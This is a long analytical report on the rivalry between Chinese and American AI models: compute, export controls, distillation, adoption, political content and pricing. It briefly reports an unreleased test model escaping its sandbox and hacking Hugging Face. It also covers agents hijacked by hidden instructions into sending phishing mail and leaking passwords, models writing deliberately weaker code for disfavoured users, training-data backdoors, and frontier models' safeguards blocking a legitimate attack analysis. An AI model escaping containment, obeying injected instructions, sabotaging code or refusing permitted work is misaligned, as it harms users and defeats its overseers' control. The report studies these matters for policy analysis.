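Most comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, but American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released to the public. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, and CAISI measured it at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, far above Opus 4.8. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased test model had broken out of a supposedly sealed environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. The true gap could therefore be wider or narrower than the public one, but wider seems more likely because American laboratories have much more compute.

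A test score measures how well one copy of a model works. A country that wants AI to write much of its software or run its factories needs to run many copies at once. DeepSeek's founder put China's computing power at 5 percent of America's. If that is roughly right, China could match an American model's score and still get far less work out of its own models. Open release helps foreign users, because foreign hosts supply the chips, but it doesn't help users inside China.

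### Why compute limits the Chinese laboratories

The first and largest stage of training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active weights. If Moonshot trained a model of this kind on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure, but a typical order of magnitude), it would need about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Laboratories get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At this rate, the run would need about 6,000 H100s for three months, and a run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 in the same time.

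A shortage of chips causes problems at every later stage. The lab can run fewer experiments before the main training run, so it has to guess more about which design will work. It has less compute for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. After release, chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model. If the lab serves fewer customers, it also earns less money to buy or rent more chips.

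Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and that training Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10^26. No Chinese model had reached 10^26 by late October 2026. Chinese laboratories are therefore at least 20 months behind in the size of their largest training runs, but their models are roughly half a year behind in capability. They have compensated for their smaller runs in several ways.

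### Efficiency, rented chips and smuggled chips

Better methods explain a large part of how close the Chinese models are. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, but Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than 100 times DeepSeek's estimated 4.2 × 10^24. DeepSeek's model came out five months later, so its designers could learn from earlier work. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but even a large error in the estimates would leave a big difference.

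K3.1 Pro is a recent example of the same kind of saving. Moonshot kept K3 as the base and improved it with further reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, so it didn't have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. It also replaced some of the network's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, with a sparse version that makes fewer comparisons on long texts.

However, efficiency can help Chinese laboratories catch up only so far. They publish many of their methods, and American laboratories can apply them with far more chips, so a better method narrows the gap only until American laboratories adopt it.

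Chinese companies have also rented American chips. Until last month, export controls mostly restricted where chips could physically go. A data centre in Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing, whose engineers logged in remotely. Tom's Hardware calls this an open secret. For training, renting works almost as well as owning the chips, although the customer has to send its data abroad and can lose access at short notice.

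Smuggling gets the chips themselves into China. Typically, an intermediary buys servers for a data centre in a third country and then re-exports them. Smuggled chips come without the maker's support and often in small lots, so they are harder to combine into the very large clusters that frontier training needs. The size of this secret trade is uncertain, but Washington considers it so serious that it has just added licence requirements for five countries, citing the risk of diversion. Tom's Hardware connects the tighter rules to a recent scandal involving Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed.

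### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The White House made the same complaint in an April memorandum. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" activities, according to The Korea Times.

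Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, quotes a July post in which he wrote, "Open source is not open season on American IP." Bessent also raised the possibility of using the Entity List, which names companies that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. According to Rogin and Frankel, Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favoured a harsher approach to Chinese AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available.

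Moonshot denies the accusation, and other leading Chinese laboratories have rejected similar ones. All these companies have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the access that distillers would be abusing, and they compete with the resulting models. Chinese laboratories would lose customers and face sanctions if they admitted to distillation. The government agencies may have better evidence than the companies, but we can't tell from their accusation or Anthropic's how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

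Some researchers doubt that distillation contributed very much, and a rough calculation partly supports them. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a tenth of one percent of the 30 trillion in the training run above. Distillation on this scale can't replace the first stage of training. It also can't fully explain how a model beats its supposed teachers, as K3 did at launch when it led all models on Artificial Analysis's office-automation test.

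But the number of tokens is a poor measure of their value. In the later stages of training, a laboratory teaches the model to reason, use tools and finish long tasks, which takes far fewer examples than earlier training. Tens of billions of tokens from a stronger model would be a very large supply for those stages. Distillation also spares the laboratory the work of finding out which examples are useful. It could therefore save a Chinese laboratory a good deal of time, even if it does not account for most of what its model can do.

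The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness in hacking. Closed American models refuse many requests to write attacks, so a laboratory that copied their answers would find little to copy on this subject. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into this skill, which would also fit the results.

American laboratories have made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information has reported that these measures are now affecting DeepSeek. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to prove that the defences were responsible, because new chip restrictions arrived within weeks of them.

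### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, US rules have restricted remote access to advanced American chips as well as shipments of them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

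The threshold is 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 points, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. By the estimate above, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years.

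A company can't avoid the rule just by dividing its work between sites, because the threshold applies to data centres in different places if they share work as one system. The rule also covers a data centre that imported its chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies.

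Parts of the rule may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Whether the rule applies depends on what the supplier knows, so enforcement will rely on how well suppliers and data centres check who their customers are. A Chinese company could still use a foreign front company or several small, unconnected data centres, although large training runs would be difficult to spread across them.

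The early effects seem large. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Less frequent releases would widen the average gap even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, which is an optimistic assumption for a laboratory with fewer chips. Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the company's best model is between 6 and 12 months behind at any time, or 9 on average. With a release once a year, it is between 6 and 18 months behind, or 12 on average.

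### Whether the controls work

Supporters of export controls argue that chips are the only part of AI the United States can withhold, since methods spread through papers and weights can be downloaded. The Chinese labs' behaviour is good evidence that the controls are limiting them. Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors about the shortage, and a company gains little by telling investors it lacks something it needs. Anthropic, which supports the controls, benefits from them because they slow its competitors.

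Critics reply that the controls create the rival they are meant to prevent. Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue, experience and demanding customers. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative. Each laboratory that switches makes it easier for the next one to leave Nvidia. The shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese laboratories to find more efficient methods. Much of this argument comes from Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls.

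The Huawei argument is stronger than the efficiency argument. Efficient methods tend to reach American laboratories too, whereas a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers would permanently reduce Washington's leverage. China was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022, so Huawei would have grown anyway, but probably more slowly if its best potential customers could have kept buying from Nvidia.

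Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's new Rubin chip at 35 to 50 quadrillion, roughly 17 to 25 times as many. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Memory speed matters more for running models, because the chips often sit idle until data arrives. The smaller gap there helps explain how DeepSeek can serve customers on Huawei chips at all. Training depends more on arithmetic speed and on thousands of chips working together without faults.

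None of the leading Chinese models was trained on Chinese chips. Huawei has trained its Pangu language models on its Ascend chips, so large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but Pangu is not among China's leading models. People in this debate often say instead that nobody has trained a frontier Chinese model on Chinese chips. That is true but uninformative, because by Epoch's measure no Chinese model has been at the frontier since 2023.

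The Huawei results that DeepSeek and MiniMax announced in early December are about running models, not training them. A laboratory that had trained a flagship entirely on Chinese chips would have good reason to announce it, since Chinese state media report such news eagerly. So it is probably true that none of the five main laboratories has trained its flagship this way. But the evidence is mostly that none has said it did, and the laboratories don't always disclose which chips they used. A single announcement could overturn the claim.

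Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. If the next two or three years matter most, for instance because AI begins to speed up its own development, a few more months of American lead could justify strengthening Huawei in the long run. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a few months matter little, and the United States will have given up a large market and much of its influence over Chinese AI. The measurements can't settle this, but they suggest that the controls have deprived Chinese laboratories of a great deal of compute and, so far, reduced their models' capability only modestly.

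## How the models spread and what influence that gives Beijing

Chinese models cost little and anyone can run them, so they have spread widely even though the best American models are ahead. Nobody has a direct count of their use. The available figures cover downloads from Hugging Face, tokens sent through OpenRouter and the models that researchers name in their papers.

### Downloads and adapted models

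Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from its platform in the year to February 2026. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative New York think tank, puts the American share at 36.5 percent. A Stanford analysis of the year to August 2025, reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gave much lower figures of 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States.

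Much of the difference probably comes from the counting method. Models from individuals and groups with no clear home country make up about half of all downloads, but Hugging Face's shares for China and the United States leave less than a quarter for everyone else. By either count, China leads the United States by only about a tenth.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A server may download the same model every time it restarts, while a bank may download a model once and use it for millions of customers. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion weights took 83 percent of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. The totals therefore mostly reflect small, older models and are weak evidence about the use of large ones such as Kimi K3.

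Alibaba has claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months. Fortune (2026) compared this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the 3 billion is Alibaba's own count, and Alibaba seems to count more generously than Hugging Face does. Alibaba reports more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, whereas Hugging Face found 151,448, according to Constellation Research. Even the lower number is 2.6 times the number of Meta derivatives, and developers added about 200 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Derivatives are better evidence of interest than downloads because somebody had to make each one, though many are only compressed copies.

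The Trivium China Podcast estimates that roughly 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese models. Most of those use Alibaba's models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited. CAISI found that a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

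### Tokens sent through OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens it passes to each model. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 percent of them in late 2024, and by April 2026 Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 percent, according to the Manhattan Institute. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* put the share at close to two-thirds in July. Free offers don't explain the growth, because free Chinese models carried only about 10 percent of the traffic.

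In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and together they processed 111 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is 53 percent of all traffic, and the total Chinese share must be higher because some models outside the top nine are also Chinese. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash handled 31 percent of all traffic. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion tokens.

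OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. If the People's Daily figure of 500 trillion tokens a day is right, OpenRouter carries less in a week than China's total usage in half a day. Its data exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. They also exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the makers' own apps and paid interfaces, which is probably the larger omission. OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking in the year that Journal du Net studied, most likely because its customers go to it directly.

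Developers who use a marketplace have chosen to shop around, so they probably care more about price than most customers. A token of routine text also counts as much as a token of difficult programming. Yicai Global notes that American models remain highly competitive for the tasks people pay most for.

### Research papers and company records

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million scientific articles for the names of language models. One program checked that a word such as "Falcon" referred to the model and not the bird. A second classified whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it, and a third removed statements about using AI to help write the article. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The second program's classifications matched labels from DeepSeek V4 Flash, itself a Chinese open-weight model, about 89 percent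 of the time.

Studies that compare many models tend to include whatever is popular, so papers that use a single model family are better evidence of what researchers prefer. Of the 16,125 single-family papers in the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent used an open-weight family. Chinese families accounted for 60.5 percent of that open-weight use, mostly because of Qwen, so about 27 percent of single-family papers used a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT models still accounted for 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023.

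Researchers in China account for much of the Chinese models' share. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that papers with an author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open-weight family in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2 percent, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. In 2026, these papers also had an 18.5 percent chance of using other open-weight models and about a 72 percent chance of using closed ones. The 9.2 percent figure is probably a little low, because papers that used open-weight models were more likely to lack the data on authors' institutions needed for the estimate. Publication also takes months, so the newest models hardly appear in the data.

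Companies rarely say which models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months looking into this, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model.

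### National models with a Chinese base

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's national AI programme. Its configuration files then showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Abeja, another Japanese developer with Geniac funding, built its model on Qwen, as did the team behind Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

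Building a national model from a Chinese open-weight one is sensible for a smaller country, because the country avoids the most expensive stage of training and can spend its budget on local languages and law. But the public may not learn where the model came from, since anyone can rename it.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The committee thinks models are a harder case because officials can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed derivative of a Chinese model inside a company's software. But models are easier in one way, because a downloaded model runs without further contact with its developer, whereas network equipment needs its maker's updates. Whether building on a Chinese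 model gives Beijing influence depends on what is already in the weights and on what users will later need from the developer.

### Political content

Chinese laboratories have to follow Beijing's rules on content, and some of the effect is in the weights, so it remains in downloaded copies of the models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, and the difference also appeared in English.

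The results vary widely by language, though. When CAISI later put sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Chinese speakers outside China, in Singapore for example, would therefore see far more of this content than a company's English-speaking customers. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, an American organisation that tracks misinformation, found that leading Chinese systems repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60 percent of the time.

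Developers can remove at least some of the censorship in Chinese models. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. It then gave both models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT also sells distilled models, though not ones with a Chinese source, so it benefits if customers think distillation is safe. Rakuten, Abeja and Sea-Lion adapted Chinese weights directly, which may preserve more of the original behaviour than training a separate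 model on its answers.

Official testing has become less informative. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship, even though the administration's own AI plan directs it to study the subject. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

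Political content is the best-documented kind of influence, but its effect on opinion is unknown because these tests measured only what models write, not whether readers came to believe it.

### Hijacking, flawed code and hidden triggers

Many companies now use models as agents that read documents, send emails and run programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. In simulations, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents using American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

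OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model did, so publishing a model's weights doesn't make it easy to hijack. The weakness of the Chinese models is at least as likely to come from neglect as from what the Manhattan Institute calls "perhaps a deliberate decision", and a newer result fits neglect better. When CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 this summer, none worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models. Whatever the cause, criminals can hijack a weak model as easily as a Chinese spy agency can, so the weakness gives Beijing little advantage over anyone else.

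Tests of code written by Chinese models are more troubling. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that mentioning topics such as Tibet or the Uyghurs made R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when the topic had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of the worst, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130 percent.

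Both results could come from a developer training a model to sabotage certain users, or they could be accidental. Training a model to be guarded or hostile about some subjects might affect how carefully it works when they come up. Both firms sell security services, Booz Allen largely to the US government. Their percentages show how much the rate of flawed code changed, but not how often the code was flawed to begin with. Still, a ministry that uses a Chinese coding model should check the code, and should probably not tell the model whom it is working for.

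The most serious fear is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data can be enough to create one. A laboratory that controls all its training data could do this more easily than an outsider, and Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work.

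Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to come across it among a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Having the weights is of limited help, because nobody can tell what a model has been trained to do by reading billions of numbers. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in any model, as the Manhattan Institute acknowledges. That is somewhat reassuring, given how many people have examined these models, but there could still be a trigger that nobody has hit yet.

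### Where the data go

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, Semafor reported. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to a Chinese company, which has to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. If they use the same model through an American host, their questions go to that host instead. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't send its questions to anyone else.

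This answer applies better to chatbots than to agents. An agent with access to both private files and the internet could send data out if someone hijacked it or if it had a backdoor, no matter where the server was. The owner can prevent this by limiting which outside addresses the agent can reach.

A server outside China may still belong to a Chinese company. The Decoder reports that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in African countries. Customers who use the models this way send their data to Huawei, even though the weights are public.

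### Standards and chips

The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for foreign users to leave. Published weights do little to bind users, though, because the usual server software shares OpenAI's request format, and a developer can often replace one model with another by changing a few settings. Chinese models also run mostly on American hardware. Nvidia still dominates the chips they use, as daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* points out.

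Chips could become a stronger source of influence if Chinese laboratories adapt their models to Huawei's products first and best. A government that buys its model, cloud service and chips together from Huawei would have to replace all three to change supplier, while one that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips can replace the model alone. This is still only a possibility, though DeepSeek's work with Huawei has made it more realistic. Huawei's chips are too far behind Nvidia's to attract many foreign buyers who can get Nvidia's.

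### Withholding the next version

Japan can keep running Rakuten AI 3.0 even if DeepSeek closes or Beijing bans exports, because a copy is stored on Japanese machines. But nobody outside DeepSeek can use its next model until the company publishes it.

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, a country that had built on their weights would notice little at first because its services would keep working. Over the following year or two, the model would fall behind newer ones and its knowledge would become outdated. Developers there could correct some faults by fine-tuning, but they couldn't turn it into a next-generation model without paying for large-scale training. They would eventually want to switch to another base model, and although they could reuse their training data and tests, they would have to repeat the adaptation. The House committee says replacing a model in a product can take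 months.

So if Beijing withheld a new version, users would lose roughly those months of work plus the difference in quality between the new Chinese model and the best alternative anyone can download. Good open-weight models from other countries weaken the threat. The House committees concluded that the United States currently has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, which makes the threat stronger. Using the threat would also hurt Beijing, because other countries would then avoid Chinese models.

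Beijing has at least considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models. The commerce ministry's talks with companies this summer covered open-weight models and even unreleased ones, but there was no timetable and it was not certain that anything would follow, according to Quartz (2026). The draft export rules of October are much milder. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind, and that it would then probably close itself off and withhold the details, as it did with COVID-19. Countries that depend on Chinese weights might get little warning.

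The laboratories' own commercial decisions have so far done little harm to foreign users. A national programme that adapts Alibaba's smaller Qwen4 models, for example, was not affected when the company closed Qwen4-Max. Companies can also release a model on stricter terms, as Moonshot does for large hosts. But most Chinese licences remain generous. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81 percent of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29 percent of American releases.

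Closed American models carry a different risk, since the supplier can refuse a request or cut off a customer immediately. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A government that worries about both kinds of dependence could keep a downloaded model as a reserve, whichever supplier it normally uses.

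### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Beijing now has an institution through which it can share AI with other governments. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela also signed, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the total to 36.

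The agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as part of a Chinese bid to set the rules for how the world uses AI. WAICO's message is that every country should have access to AI and that development matters alongside safety, which appeals to governments that resent American chip controls and closed models. But CIGI, a Canadian think tank, notes in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that the founding announcement does not explicitly promise open models.

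Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade ago to lend to developing countries. WAICO is less useful to Beijing as a means of pressure than the bank could be, because the bank has to approve and release money for each project, whereas foreign users already have the Chinese models. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also "meter" it, but WAICO can't meter models that anyone can download without joining. If Chinese laboratories kept their best models closed, Beijing could offer WAICO's members access that it refused to others, which would give governments a reason to join and to avoid offending Beijing.

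## What free weights do to prices and to American laboratories

Most American companies that have moved work to Chinese models did so to save money. Two formulas explain why the models are cheap and why American laboratories struggle to match their prices.

### Two formulas

A host that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its training. The host's main cost is hardware, and any rival can download the same weights, so a host that charges much more than the hardware costs will lose customers. Competition therefore pushes the price towards this level:

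*price per million tokens ≈ hourly cost of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens it produces in an hour*

Suppose the hardware costs $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second. That makes 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the host about $0.42. If the hardware sits idle half the time, the cost doubles.

A closed laboratory has the same kind of running cost, *c*, for each million tokens. It must also recover the cost of training, *F*, from all the tokens it sells before the model goes out of date. If *Q* is that number in millions, then:

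*average cost per million tokens = c + F/Q*

With a training cost *F* of $1 billion and sales *Q* of 100 trillion tokens, *F/Q* is $10 per million tokens, far more than the running cost *c* of $0.42. If cheaper models take half of those sales, *F/Q* rises to $20. The laboratory can't easily raise its price to cover this, because it would lose still more customers. In the short run, it gains from selling at any price above *c*, since it has already spent *F*. The lost sales become a problem later, when investors decide whether to pay for the next model.

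List prices vary widely. According to Fortune (2026), Z.ai charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, close to the cost in the example. In October, the same amount of output cost $10 from Kimi K3.1 Pro and $50 from Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, according to the Russian business magazine Inc.

K3.1 Pro costs much more than $0.42 partly because it needs more hardware. At two bytes a weight, it takes up about 24 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 an hour per chip, they cost $72 an hour, so a host charging $10 per million output tokens would break even at 7.2 million tokens an hour, the same output as in the first example but from 24 chips. A machine this size can probably produce more than that when it serves many users at once, so part of the $10 is likely margin.

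Moonshot can protect that margin because its licence requires large hosts to negotiate. It wants up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that 张 cites in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article about an Epoch AI study. A 30 percent share would raise the break-even price in the first example from $0.42 to about $0.60.

The same study tracked a case in which hosts could compete freely. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August at half price and published the weights. Other hosts offered the model within hours, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88 to 22 percent. Total use rose by 17 percent, but Z.ai's own volume fell by 70 percent. Epoch also estimates that only about 8 percent of customer spending on DeepSeek's models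 reaches DeepSeek.

### From lower prices to a smaller American lead

Some Americans fear that cheap Chinese models will force American laboratories to cut prices, which would reduce their revenue. Investors would then give them less money, they would buy less compute, and the American lead over China would shrink. This fear starts from the laboratories' business plan, which Chan (2026) describes in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* as a bet that fees would repay the cost of data centres and ever larger training runs.

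Prices have fallen, mainly for the smaller American models. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent this summer, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Even after Luna's price cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 percent less per task and scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index (Shao and Graylin 2026, *Has the AI race shifted*). The analyst Patience (2026, *Patience on AI*) says that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". That seems right for routine work, but Anthropic charged the same $50 for Fable's output in October as in July, even after K3 had come out at $15.

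Some discounts don't appear in list prices. Pylon, which makes customer-support software, received about $1.6 million of free tokens from one supplier this year, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026).

The evidence that American laboratories are losing revenue is weaker, though many companies have moved some work to Chinese models. Coinbase's chief executive says the company halved its AI spending by steering employees to Kimi and GLM, and DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but says it runs only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all through American providers. Harvey, a legal AI company, tries GLM-5.2 first and switches to Fable 5 when a task proves too hard.

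Most of these companies still buy from American laboratories, but they buy less for each job. Cursor calculated that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor sells Composer, so it had a reason to publicise this comparison.

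In July, 6.1 percent of the payments company Ramp's business customers that buy AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January, Fortune reported. But Chinese models handled 57 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in one week that month. Many companies probably use Chinese models through a marketplace or inside another product, and because the tokens are cheap, a large share of them can be a small share of spending.

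Anthropic's revenue is still growing quickly, but the growth is slowing. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares*. It was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Keep Nasdaq Charged*, and the nine-month total of $33.24 billion implies at most $4.8 billion in the first. Revenue therefore grew by about 140 percent from the first quarter to the second and by less than 50 percent from the second to the third. A company of this size would slow down anyway, so we can't tell from these figures how much cheap models contributed to the slowdown.

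OpenAI looks more vulnerable. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, mostly blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Disappointed customers now have cheaper alternatives, including Chinese models, but they could also have gone to Anthropic or Google.

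Chinese revenue is a poor measure of what American laboratories have lost, because their losses could be much larger than Chinese gains. Epoch estimated in September that six leading Chinese AI firms together earned $11 billion a year, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). But when a customer moves a job from Fable to GLM-5.3-Flash, Anthropic may lose $50 while Z.ai or another host gains 50 cents, and the customer saves the rest.

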